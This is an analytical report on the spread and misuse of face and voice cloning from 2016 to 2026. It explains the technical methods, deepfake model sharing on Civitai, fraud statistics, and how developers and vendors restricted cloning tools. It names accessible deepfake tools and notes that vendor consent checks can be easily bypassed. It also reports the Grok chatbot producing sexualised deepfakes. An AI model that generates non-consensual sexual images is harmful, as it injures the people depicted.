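The name comes from the second step. If landmark *k* lies at *d*ₖ in the video frame and at *s*ₖ in the photograph, the model assumes that a nearby point *z* in the frame corresponds to this place in the photograph:

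*T*(*z*) ≈ *s*ₖ + *J*ₖ (*z* − *d*ₖ)

The matrix *J*ₖ lets the area around a landmark rotate and stretch instead of only sliding along with it, which makes this a first-order approximation. *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (2020) reports that, in tests on footage of people doing tai chi, a version with neither the matrices nor the marking of hidden areas lost track of body parts 2.75 times as often as the full model. The matrices seem to matter less for faces, since the video-call researchers left them out and saw no strong effect on quality.

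The further the head turns from its position in the photograph, the more detail the decoder has to fill in. Animation also keeps the photograph's background and clothes, so a person who wanted the target's face in a particular film still needed a face swap.

### Swapping from one photograph

In November 2023, Han and colleagues found that roop, which its makers described as a one-click face swap, was widely used on the MrDeepFakes forum. Of the 141 code projects that forum members had linked to, 17 were, like roop, part of a new class of tools that can work from a few pictures of the target, in some cases only one.

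These tools replace the target's own decoder with a general one. A face-recognition network reduces the photograph *p* to a list of numbers *e*(*p*) that summarises whose face it is. A second network *G*, which its developers have trained on a great many people, redraws each frame *b* with that identity:

swapped face = *G*(*b*, *e*(*p*))

The older method stored the target's appearance in *D*ₐ, which the user had to train. This method stores it in *e*(*p*), which is computed in one pass through an already trained network. Google had done the same for voices in 2018 with its speaker embeddings. A forum member would once have needed days to collect enough pictures of a private person's face, but this method needs only one picture from a social-media profile.

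Some forum members praised the new tools for simple videos, but others complained that they failed on complicated ones. In a forum discussion that Han and colleagues quote, the makers of Swapface, a commercial program, admitted that every deepfake method works poorly on faces turned sideways or only partly visible. Quick tools took over the cheap end of the market, while buyers of difficult scenes kept paying specialists who trained a model on thousands of images.

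The one-photograph method also suits live video, because there is no training to wait for. Deep-Live-Cam, a later free program, applies it to webcam video, so the user can appear in a video call with a face taken from a single photograph. Face2Face had worked live in 2016, but it altered an existing clip, while a live swap makes new footage of a target who may never have been filmed.

Face swapping is difficult on a live call because the impostor cannot discard a bad frame. A hand in front of the mouth or a turn of the head creates the partial and sideways views that the tools handle badly. But video calls are often small, compressed and poorly lit, and people expect them to glitch. None of the studies cited here measured how often a live swap fools the person at the other end.

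### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

Face swapping and animation start from existing pictures or film. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022, produce a new picture from a written description. An ordinary user cannot get a good likeness of most people from these generators, because the training data contains too few pictures of each person. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model.

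Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this cheap. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights *W*, it leaves *W* alone and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *B A*

Suppose *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, so it contains nine million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 96,000, about one percent as many. Training therefore needs less memory, and the correction is a small file that others can download and add to their own copy of the model.

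In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted such files on the sharing site Civitai. They collected the records of every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after a preliminary check showed that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. They found 34,439 models, downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths also carried the LoRA tag. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400, or nearly 80 a day.

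Tags are imprecise, so the researchers also examined a smaller group of models by hand. They took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, whose names showed that they were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open generator. They left out models with very few downloads, and read each model's name and description to decide whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person.

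| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of identifiable people | 810 | 1,271 |
| Share of those depicting women | 95.4% | 97.0% |

In the last two columns, only 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion models depicted a real person, compared with 29 percent of the Flux models, although Flux had been available for less than five months. Hawkins and colleagues link the jump to Flux's better quality and its suitability for LoRA. Uploads of celebrity models also rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux was released, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

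Women made up 96 percent of the people depicted overall. Many were actresses and singers, but Hawkins and colleagues also found someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Requests for new models also mostly targeted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the bounties on Civitai, which are rewards users offer for work they want done, and found 289 deepfake requests aimed at women and 31 at men.

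Each model took little effort to make. Descriptions of popular models mention about 200 pictures of the person, and many mention as few as 20, compared with the thousands recommended for DeepFaceLab. Hawkins and colleagues report that training can take 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a figure they took from online tutorials and did not test themselves. Their conclusion that an ordinary laptop is enough seems optimistic, because a card with that much memory, such as the RTX 3090s in James Betker's basement, is at the top of the gaming range.

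However, a person who downloads a finished model does not need to train anything. About 2,800 people had uploaded the celebrity models, including one who uploaded 975, and there were more than 5,000 downloads for every uploader. Hobbyists had shared RVC voice models on Discord in the same way, with some people training models that others downloaded.

The 14.9 million downloads may represent fewer than 14.9 million users, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. The count also excludes models shared privately and doesn't show how many pictures people made with each model. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they could not say how good the likenesses were.

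### Apps, websites and a chatbot

Phone apps such as ZAO and FaceApp already let ordinary people make fake pictures and videos effortlessly, Petrov and colleagues noted in 2020. Later services let people with no skill make fake nudes, the most harmful use of the technology. An article published by USENIX, an association of computing researchers, describes a study of 20 websites that were turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes in August 2024. Most paid people who brought in customers a commission of up to half the sale. Some rented out their underlying service so that others could open similar sites without building anything.

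By 2026 people could make sexualised deepfakes with Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the deepfakes. Grok's users did not have to find a forum, choose a model or own a graphics card to make them.

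Yet people still ask strangers for help, even though one photograph and a website are now enough. Requests increased on the message board 4chan after MrDeepFakes closed, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). Requesters there post a photograph and say what they want, and providers with the models, hardware and know-how make it, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). Requesters probably turn to these providers because the websites cost money and mainstream products refuse many requests, while a skilled person with open models can do the work for free and without restrictions.

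### Why faces took a different route from voices

Laboratories produced the first convincing results for both faces and voices, but the steps that followed came in a different order. A student imitated the voice cloning system in Google's paper, and voice cloning reached the public in 2023, when ElevenLabs offered a much better model through a web form. With faces, someone packaged an amateur's method as a program within weeks, forum members spent years teaching others to use it, and a large company's general-purpose chatbot came late. Phone apps are a partial exception because they existed by 2020, but people who wanted to choose both the face and the footage mostly learned from one another.

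The main reason was probably data. To train one encoder and two decoders, a hobbyist needed pictures of two people, and there were plenty of celebrity pictures online. Cloning a voice from a short clip required a model already trained on thousands of speakers, and in 2018 Google had the best collection of recordings. The voice method was therefore harder to start with than the face method, but easier to repeat for new people. The two technologies became much more alike once general identity models arrived for faces.

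Demand also mattered, because 96 percent of paid requests on MrDeepFakes were for sexual videos, which few reputable companies would have wanted to sell. Volunteers therefore did the work of a company's designers and support staff. Voice cloning had respectable customers from the start, such as audiobook publishers and film-dubbing studios, and they gave investors a reason to fund a polished product.

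The contrast has limits, since forum members followed research closely. Han and colleagues traced the code members shared to 43 academic papers, six of them from the same year. Voice cloning also had hobbyists, including Betker and the users of RVC. Still, in 2017 the leading laboratories were roughly the right place to watch for cloned voices, but not for swapped faces.

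## 2019 to 2026: when misuse followed, and how much

The fraud usually described as the first to use a cloned voice hit a British energy company. Its chief executive transferred money because he believed he was speaking to his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer attributed the voice to software. That may be right, but the victim's memory of the call can't rule out a skilled human mimic. Sharma and colleagues cite a larger fraud, in which criminals used executives' cloned voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million.

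Recordings leave better evidence than telephone conversations because investigators can examine a saved message. In another case that Sharma and colleagues cite, a high-school athletic director used voice cloning to make it sound as if his principal had made racist remarks. A political consultant's robocall played a recording in a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in a primary.

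### Weeks for voices, longer for video calls

Misuse followed almost as soon as voice cloning became cheap. ElevenLabs launched its service in January 2023, and users soon began abusing it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) refers to Fortune's March 2023 coverage of scammers who used such tools to imitate relatives. That coverage appeared about six weeks after the launch, but the scams must have happened earlier, and the scammers may have used another company's tool.

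The best-known fraud by video call came in 2024. A Hong Kong finance worker at the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a call in which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were fakes. Arshad reports that the worker had suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the others on the call looked and sounded familiar.

Arshad does not describe how the fraudsters worked, so the lag between the tools appearing and the fraud could be several months or several years. A skilled user of DeepFaceLab could have prepared face-swapped footage years earlier, but swapping faces live from a single photograph and making a good copy of each colleague's voice had only recently become easy.

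Live fakes still had visible faults. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes fraudulent job interviews in which applicants' lips did not match their speech, and interviewers heard coughs and sneezes but did not see them. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime to the FBI. The applicants mostly seemed to want access to a company's network, so the money lost understates the risk.

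Family-emergency scams were still working in 2026. In May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, who was in fact at work the whole time. Del Mastro heard what she took to be her daughter crying and apologising before the caller cut the voice off. She followed his orders for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places.

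Del Mastro was certain that she had heard her daughter's voice. But a few seconds of sobbing would be hard to identify even without the stress of a threat, and kidnappers' accomplices could fake such calls long before software could. Her story is good evidence of the fraud but weaker evidence that the voice was cloned. The same is true of most telephone cases, because few people record unexpected calls.

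### How a crime comes to count as AI-related

The FBI published its first annual figures for AI-related crime in April 2026 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). In 2025, Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 2.2 percent of all complaints it received, and reported losses of $893 million, 4.3 percent of all reported losses.

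The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, so these figures do not measure voice and face cloning. The label covers chatbots that write a scammer's messages and fake profiles as well as cloned voices. A person who lost money on a bogus AI trading program could also count, even if the fraudster used no AI, while a victim who never suspected a clone would not mention one. The total therefore includes some cases that don't involve cloning and misses others that do, and nobody knows which error is larger.

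| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
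| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Some of it involves cloning, such as fake investment clubs that the FBI says use artificial videos and voices of celebrities and company heads. But the FBI also describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of written conversations at once, and it doesn't separate the losses from the two methods.

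The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, sometimes by telephone or video, to redirect a company's payment. American AI-related losses in this category in 2025 were only slightly larger than Arup's loss, so one more case of that size would have nearly doubled the total. Annual totals are therefore a poor guide to the trend in this kind of fraud.

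The FBI's full breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million. Almost 9,000 complaints and $95 million are missing without explanation, although every complaint is supposed to have one type. If some of the missing complaints belong to the categories above, the shares given for them are minimums.

The FBI also reports that victims lost over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, the category that includes calls like Del Mastro's. The FBI does not make clear whether that figure covers only cases in which AI was suspected. Either way, it is a tiny part of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime that year.

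### Surveys and the three-second headline

Most victims never appear in the FBI's files. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 adults, recruited largely by dialling random telephone numbers. Of the scams they described, 7 percent had reached federal law enforcement, and 13 percent had reached either law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. Gallup estimated that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, with a range of $33 billion to $114 billion. The range is wide because a few very large losses strongly affect the average.

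Respondents to the same survey said that 12 percent of the scams included "AI or a deepfake", more than five times the share in complaints to the FBI. One likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone directly, while the FBI relies on victims to mention AI. But respondents judged for themselves whether AI was involved, and the question did not distinguish a cloned voice from a computer-written email. The 12 percent represents about 57 of 472 scams.

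Banks, telephone companies and technology firms paid for Gallup's survey, but it at least used a random sample and published its questions. Vendors' surveys usually deserve less trust. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) presents a survey of 1,614 adults for Truecaller and concludes that AI scams are pushing the country into "communication paralysis". Truecaller sells an app that identifies callers, so it benefits if readers agree. Surveys of any size are also limited because people who hang up on a strange call usually can't tell whether AI was involved.

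Larger estimates can be based on the same few complaints. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is about seven times the FBI's $893 million, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's numbers to allow for unreported crime. That is reasonable for fraud in general, but it also multiplies every error in labeling complaints as AI-related.

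The claim that a criminal needs only "three seconds of audio" comes from the security-software company McAfee, which reported that a three-second clip produced a clone with an 85 percent match to the speaker. The three seconds are plausible, since VALL-E and Qwen3-TTS can work from clips that short. The 85 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how McAfee measured it, because likeness scores depend heavily on the speaker-recognition model. It also isn't the probability that the clone would fool a relative. The claim describes what a tool can do with a good clip, but the amount of harm also depends on how many criminals use the tool and how often it works.

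Researchers' collections of incidents have a similar limit. Sharma and colleagues gathered 569 incidents from public databases, 1,067 reports directly from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions, and sorted them into 82 kinds of risk. This is a good way to find out what can go wrong, but the counts can't show how common each harm is, because the researchers sought out people such as voice actors and politicians. They also cite an analysis of 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians, of which 17.2 hours were fake. That proportion depends on which recordings the collectors chose, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the celebrity audio on the internet is fake.

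### Sexual images

Most of the harm from face cloning barely shows up in fraud statistics. Misuse began before the technology spread. The videos that started the craze on Reddit in 2017 were pornography made without the actresses' consent, so the first public demonstration by an amateur was also the first documented misuse.

The best evidence of scale comes from the sites where people make and trade deepfakes. On the MrDeepFakes forum, nearly all the paid requests were for sexual videos, and on Civitai, AI models of celebrities have been downloaded millions of times. But requests and downloads don't measure how many people have been victims, and many victims probably don't know that the pictures exist.

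Police figures are little help in measuring how often criminals use fabricated sexual images. In 2025, the FBI received more than 75,000 complaints about sextortion, the crime of threatening to publish sexual images of a victim. People under 20 filed 11,316 of them. In the traditional form of the crime, the criminal tricks the victim into sending real pictures, and the FBI doesn't report how many cases involved fabricated ones. It labelled 1,764 extortion complaints of all kinds as AI-related, along with 214 complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children.

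Those 214 complaints involved total losses of $9,866, about the cost of two calls like the one to Del Mastro. A ranking of AI harms by dollars lost would put them near the bottom and understate the harm.

### What a listening test leaves out

Sharma and colleagues note in their review that studies have found listeners struggle to reliably tell artificial speech from real. When the Understanding AI journalist who cloned his own voice ran an informal test, strangers did barely better than guessing at which voice was real.

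Such a score does not measure the chance that a scam call will succeed, because those listeners knew that some of the clips were fake and could take their time looking for signs of it. Del Mastro had a man shouting at her not to speak, and she heard the voice only briefly, saying that it loved her and was scared. A telephone line also removes some of the detail that reveals a clone.

Fear could make a clone more effective than a laboratory result suggests. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. But a real call is also harder for the scammer in some ways, because the person on the telephone usually knows the supposed speaker well, and most of the journalist's family did far better than strangers. A parent can also ask a question only the child could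 answer, or hang up and ring the child, which is how Del Mastro finally discovered the truth.

More importantly, a listening test measures whether people notice a fake, and a scam can succeed even when the voice is wrong. Callers were posing as grandchildren long before they could copy anyone's voice. Frightened grandparents imagined the resemblance, and callers blamed any differences on a bad line or a broken nose. So even if a clone fools 80 percent of listeners in a quiet room, that result doesn't show how much it increases a scammer's chance of success.

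### Impostors did well without cloning

A sceptic could argue that if impostors already succeeded without a copied voice, much of what they steal with one would have been stolen anyway. The tools may therefore have spread much faster than the harm.

Americans' reported losses to impostors were rising before 2023. They reported losing nearly $488 million in 2018, and PropertyCasualty360's *Imposter scams top the list of consumer fraud complaints for 2018* (2019) attributed the growth to callers who claimed to be from government agencies such as the tax authority. Reported losses exceeded $667 million in 2019, according to the FTC summary in HamletHub's *The top frauds of 2019*, which already listed "a family member with an emergency" among the common disguises. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2020* (2021) puts the 2020 figure at $1.19 billion.

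| Year | Losses to impostors reported to the FTC |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.49 billion |
| 2019 | $0.67 billion |
| 2020 | $1.19 billion |
| 2024 | $2.95 billion |
| 2025 | $3.5 billion |

The last two figures come from the FTC and from Quartz (2026). Losses grew an average of 56 percent a year from 2018 to 2020, when no cheap service could make a good copy of a stranger's voice, and about 24 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. The median loss fell from $850 in 2020 to $700 in 2025. The pandemic probably inflated the 2020 figures, so the slowdown is weak evidence, but there was no surge in losses that cloning is needed to explain.

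Many of these frauds would gain nothing from a cloned voice, because the victim has never heard the person the scammer is pretending to be. Quartz reports that bank impersonators took the largest share of the losses to fake businesses in 2025. In some of the costliest scams, victims moved money to "protect" it after receiving a false security alert, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Posing as someone's daughter with a cloned voice takes more work than posing as a bank's fraud department, because the scammer has to find a recording of her and work out whom to call.

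Family-emergency calls are therefore a better test, because a copied voice should help scammers most there. The FBI's *2021 IC3 Elder Fraud Report* and *2022 Elder Fraud Report* give figures for "grandparent" scams from just before cheap cloning arrived. InvestmentNews' *US seniors lost a reported $1.2B to investment fraud in 2023* and CyberScoop report the FBI's counts for the next two years.

| Year | Complaints about family-emergency scams | Losses |
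|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 450 | $6.5 million |
| 2022 | Almost 400 | $3.8 million |
| 2023 | 200 | – |
| 2024 | 357 | $2.7 million |
| 2025 | – | Over $5 million |

The first three rows cover victims over 60. CyberScoop describes the 2024 figure as covering scams "targeting seniors", and the 2025 figure may include all ages. Even so, complaints halved in the year that ElevenLabs launched, and reported losses in 2025 had probably not returned to their 2021 level. From 2021 to 2025, older Americans' reported losses to all online crime rose from $1.7 billion to $7.7 billion, mostly because of investment fraud, not grandparent scams.

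### The case that cloning does add harm

A few hundred complaints are arguably a thin basis for any conclusion. Most victims don't report to the FBI, and parents who wired money to a stranger to help their child may be especially ashamed. But under-reporting could hide a surge only if the share of victims who stay silent had also grown, and there is no obvious reason why it should have.

Misclassification is a more serious problem. The FBI assigns each complaint a single type, and a fake kidnapping fits its definition of extortion at least as well as it fits a grandparent scam. Older people's losses to extortion rose from $19.5 million in 2021 to $54.3 million in 2025. In December 2025 the FBI warned the public about criminals who use altered "proof-of-life" pictures to demand ransoms. Some of the growth in cloned-voice fraud could be counted as extortion, but probably not much, because losses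 in extortion complaints that mentioned AI totaled less than $3 million across all ages.

Scams may also have become more effective. The share of people reporting fraud to the FTC who had lost money rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2024, although the number of reports barely changed. More convincing fakes would produce this kind of rise, but the figures cover every type of fraud, and the largest losses were to investment schemes. Among people who reported impostors in 2025, about four in five had lost nothing.

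The sceptical argument is weakest where the victim would otherwise have checked. The Arup worker was suspicious of the request and paid only after seeing and hearing fakes of familiar colleagues. Without them, the fraud would quite likely have failed. The argument is also weak for sexual images, because the harm comes from the likeness itself and no other trick would have done the same damage. People could edit photographs before 2017, but doing it convincingly took skill, and making a convincing video took much more.

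The evidence so far supports the sceptics on ordinary consumer fraud. The price of a convincing voice clone fell by a factor of hundreds, but losses in the category most exposed to it stayed within a few million dollars a year. Losses could rise as scammers automate the laborious part of the crime, which is finding recordings and relatives.

### Data that would settle it

The official figures count victims, but the disagreement is about how many of them would have escaped without the clone. Suppose that scammers make 1,000 calls in a stranger's voice and ten people pay. With cloned voices, another 1,000 calls produce 15 payments. A perfect label would attribute all 15 to AI, although cloning added only five. More generally, with *n* calls, a chance *p* that a call succeeds and an average payment *L*, the added loss is

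*n*₁ *p*₁ *L*₁ − *n*₀ *p*₀ *L*₀

where the first term describes the world with cloning and the second the world without it. Complaints give a rough idea of the first product and no information about the second. They also don't reveal whether cloning raised the number of calls, the success rate or the amount, and each would call for a different defence.

Banks and telephone companies could supply some of the missing data by recording whether a fraudulent caller posed as someone the victim knew, and by keeping any audio they had. Investigators could then compare calls that used cloned voices with those that didn't. They would need records of failed attempts as well as successes, because *p* can't be calculated from victims alone. An experiment could estimate *p* more directly. Families would agree months in advance to receive a test call at an unknown time, and researchers would randomly assign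 a voice clone or an actor to make it. The experiment would still understate the fear caused by a real kidnapping call, because no ethics committee would let researchers threaten a family member.

An annual survey with the same questions would show the trend, but only if it were very large. Gallup's 5,173 respondents described 472 scams of all kinds. If 1% of those were family-emergency calls, there would be about five cases, too few to detect even a doubling from one year to the next.

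## 2016 to 2026: restrictions by developers, vendors and hosting sites

Between 2016 and 2026, some developers withheld their cloning models, some vendors screened their customers, and some hosting sites deleted code or expelled whole communities. A restriction of this kind delays a capability only until an equally good substitute appears. If people would have had the restricted system on date *r*, and the first substitute arrived on date *s*, then

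delay = max(0, *s* − *r*)

The delay is zero if the substitute came before the restriction. It also varies by user, because someone who can run a model from a command line may find a substitute years before someone who needs a website.

### Systems that stayed in the laboratory

In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, which could speak any typed text in a voice it had learned from about 20 minutes of recordings. Adobe never sold it. According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), the company called VoCo a research project and not yet a product. In *Adobe VoCo* (LEMMONBCN, 2016), a thread on Adobe's support forum, one user asked about a launch date and another quoted the company as saying it had not planned to release the prototype in any product. Neither statement gave safety as the reason.

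Wang and colleagues warned that Microsoft's VALL-E could be used to impersonate a specific speaker or fool systems that identify people by voice, and they suggested building a detector. They didn't say in their paper that the model would be withheld, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had withheld it because of these risks. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Meta said it was withholding the model and code for Voicebox, its June 2023 speech model, "because of the potential risks of misuse", but it named no specific harm.

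Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) described *VALL-E 2*, a successor to VALL-E that scored at least as well as real recordings on two standard test sets. They called it "purely a research project" and wrote that there were no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. Microsoft had not given anyone outside the company a copy, but the paper still included instructions on where to report abuse.

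Adobe, Microsoft and Meta never released these four systems. The table adds OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company did eventually sell to some customers.

| System | What outsiders received at first | Closest substitute | Longest plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo, November 2016 | A demonstration | Descript's service for customers' own voices, 2020 | Three to four years |
| VALL-E, January 2023 | Samples and the full method | A free copy of similar quality, by September 2024 | 20 months |
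| Voicebox, June 2023 | Samples and the method | F5-TTS, October 2024 | 16 months |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Samples and a list of uses | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None |
| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Samples and the full method | F5-TTS, October 2024 | Four months |

The figure for VoCo assumes that Adobe could have sold its prototype immediately, which is doubtful. The two comparisons with F5-TTS are loose because its developers tested it on different recordings. But F5-TTS uses the same two central ideas as Voicebox, flow matching and filling gaps in speech, and in its developers' listening test its clones scored almost as high as real recordings for likeness to the speaker.

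A copy of VALL-E with published scores took 20 months to appear. A free copy of VALL-E X, whose quality nobody measured, appeared after seven months. People who only wanted cloned speech, and didn't need to run the model themselves, hardly had to wait, because ElevenLabs opened its website the same month Microsoft published its paper.

If Microsoft had released VALL-E, hobbyists would probably have spent 2023 improving it instead of rebuilding it, and better free tools might have arrived some months earlier. The release would have mattered much less to a fraudster who could use a voice-cloning website for $5.

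### OpenAI sells the voices before the cloning

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second sample without fine-tuning. OpenAI previewed the system in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) but declined to release it widely, citing serious risks in an election year. Fortune (2024) pointed out that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public.

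By then, though, Voice Engine was already in wide use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023. From November 2023, other companies could build it into their products with six preset voices, each made from a professional actor's 15-second sample. OpenAI was therefore letting customers use a voice cloner and controlling only which samples went into it.

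This control is much tighter than a rule in the terms of service, because a customer who can't supply a sample can't clone anyone. It works only while the model stays on the company's own computers.

In March 2024, a small group of partners was testing OpenAI's voice-cloning feature. They had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. Doctors at one partner, a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, used the soundtrack of a school video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. The main drawback of withholding a system is that other patients like her go without it, and nobody knows how many did.

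More than a year after the preview, BGR noted that OpenAI still hadn't released Voice Engine. In December 2025, Salama (2025) announced "broader access" to custom voices in *Updates for developers building with voice*, but only for eligible customers, who had to go through an account director or the sales team. The same limit applied in October 2026. By then any customer could create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI told them not to request imitations of named people.

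The delay formula gives zero for Voice Engine because ElevenLabs had been selling a comparable service for 14 months before the preview. That figure probably understates the effect of OpenAI's decision to withhold the tool, since a cloning button in ChatGPT would have reached many people who had never looked for a cloning website. Sexualised deepfakes became easier to make when Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, could produce them, and OpenAI avoided the equivalent for voices.

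### Withholding the weights or the method

Microsoft withheld the weights of VALL-E 2 but published its method. Outsiders therefore had to pay to train their own model, but they did not have to work out what to train. Chen and colleagues described the network's structure, the quantity it minimises in training, and the two changes that improved on VALL-E. One change detects codes that keep recurring and alters how the model picks the next one, which stops it from getting stuck. Unstable output was among the main faults of the free VALL-E copies, so their developers could learn from the paper how to fix it.

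OpenAI disclosed far less. Its June 2024 account says that Voice Engine learned from recordings paired with transcripts and turns random noise into speech step by step. The account leaves out the model's size, the details of its design and the amount of training data.

It is hard to tell whether the secrecy delayed anyone. ElevenLabs also kept its design secret, and free models caught up because other researchers published methods that worked. James Betker had much the same idea as VALL-E a year before Microsoft's paper. But the first file of a VALL-E copy appeared within days of that paper, and the people copying it would certainly have needed longer without it. If Microsoft had published only samples, exact copies might have taken many more months or never appeared, but cloning would probably have spread almost as fast.

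Betker, a hobbyist, released Tortoise's weights but withheld the details of its training. This did not limit people who wanted to clone a voice, because they needed only the weights. Another hobbyist, Feiteng Li, released training code for VALL-E but withheld the weights. That precaution lasted four months, until someone else trained a model. Withholding weights does more than withholding a method to keep a capability from the general public, but less to slow competent rivals.

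### What a vendor can check

In early 2023, ElevenLabs offered free, anonymous voice cloning. Lajka reported that people circulated fake recordings made with the service, including Bill Gates saying that a vaccine causes AIDS and the actress Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. The company announced that misuse was increasing, began to require payment details for cloning, and claimed that it could trace any recording to the account that made it.

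Requiring payment details discourages people who want to stay anonymous, but it doesn't show whose voice a customer has uploaded. Tracing helps only after a recording has been released. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lajka that by then "the damage is done". The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 supports his point, since the consultant behind it used ElevenLabs' software to imitate Joe Biden nearly a year after the company had announced both measures.

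Another approach is to block particular voices. In March 2024, OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" to detect and refuse voices too similar to a prominent person's. Two months later, Michigan Public (2024) reported on a British-American nonprofit's attempt to clone eight politicians' voices with six public tools. ElevenLabs blocked the three Americans and two Britons but cloned Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. The other tools were more permissive. Even a list that protects a few hundred famous people can't protect a grandchild whose voice a scammer has found on social media.

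Consent recordings can protect anyone. OpenAI's version, as of October 2026, works in these steps:

1. The speaker reads out a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and agree to its use. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages, and any departure from the wording fails the check.
2. The customer uploads this recording and a separate sample of up to a minute for the model to copy.
3. The system rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers.
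4. The customer can create at most 20 such voices, and only if OpenAI has approved the organisation.

A scammer who has only a stolen clip doesn't have the first recording, but neither does someone who can no longer speak. The patient whose doctors worked from her school video would need an exception to these rules.

### Six companies and one researcher's voice

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which concluded that four of the six vendors had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Consumer Reports' researchers had tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings, as a scammer would. They also read each company's privacy policy and sent the companies questions, which not all of them answered.

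Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly available audio with those four products. Claburn lists what each company asked for:

| Company | Proof of the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | A technical check | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A technical check | Name and email address |
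| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify, Lovo, Play.ht | A ticked box or similar statement | Name and email address |

Resemble AI was the only company that both checked for consent and asked customers for more than a name and an email address. ElevenLabs had been the first to act after the abuse of 2023, but two years later it still accepted customers' claims that they had the right to clone a voice without checking them.

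NBC Miami reported a worse result from the same investigation, saying that five of the six companies had safeguards that were easy to get around. The two counts probably measure different things. Four companies had no technical check at all, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the study, notes that the checks at Descript and Resemble AI were not foolproof.

Consumer Reports picked companies with varying approaches to safety, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all vendors lack safeguards. It also used only one staff member's voice. But even a small test can show that some vendors are permissive, and a fraudster needs only one. If Descript turns scammers away, they can get past Play.ht's tick-box in a minute. Strict safeguards can therefore protect a vendor's own reputation without much reducing the supply of cloned voices.

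Consumer Reports recommended that companies require consent statements and payment cards, add watermarks, and use filters that recognise the text of typical scams. It also suggested that they supervise the making of each clone instead of leaving it to the customer. Supervision would bring back some of the cost and delay that Respeecher's clients faced in 2020.

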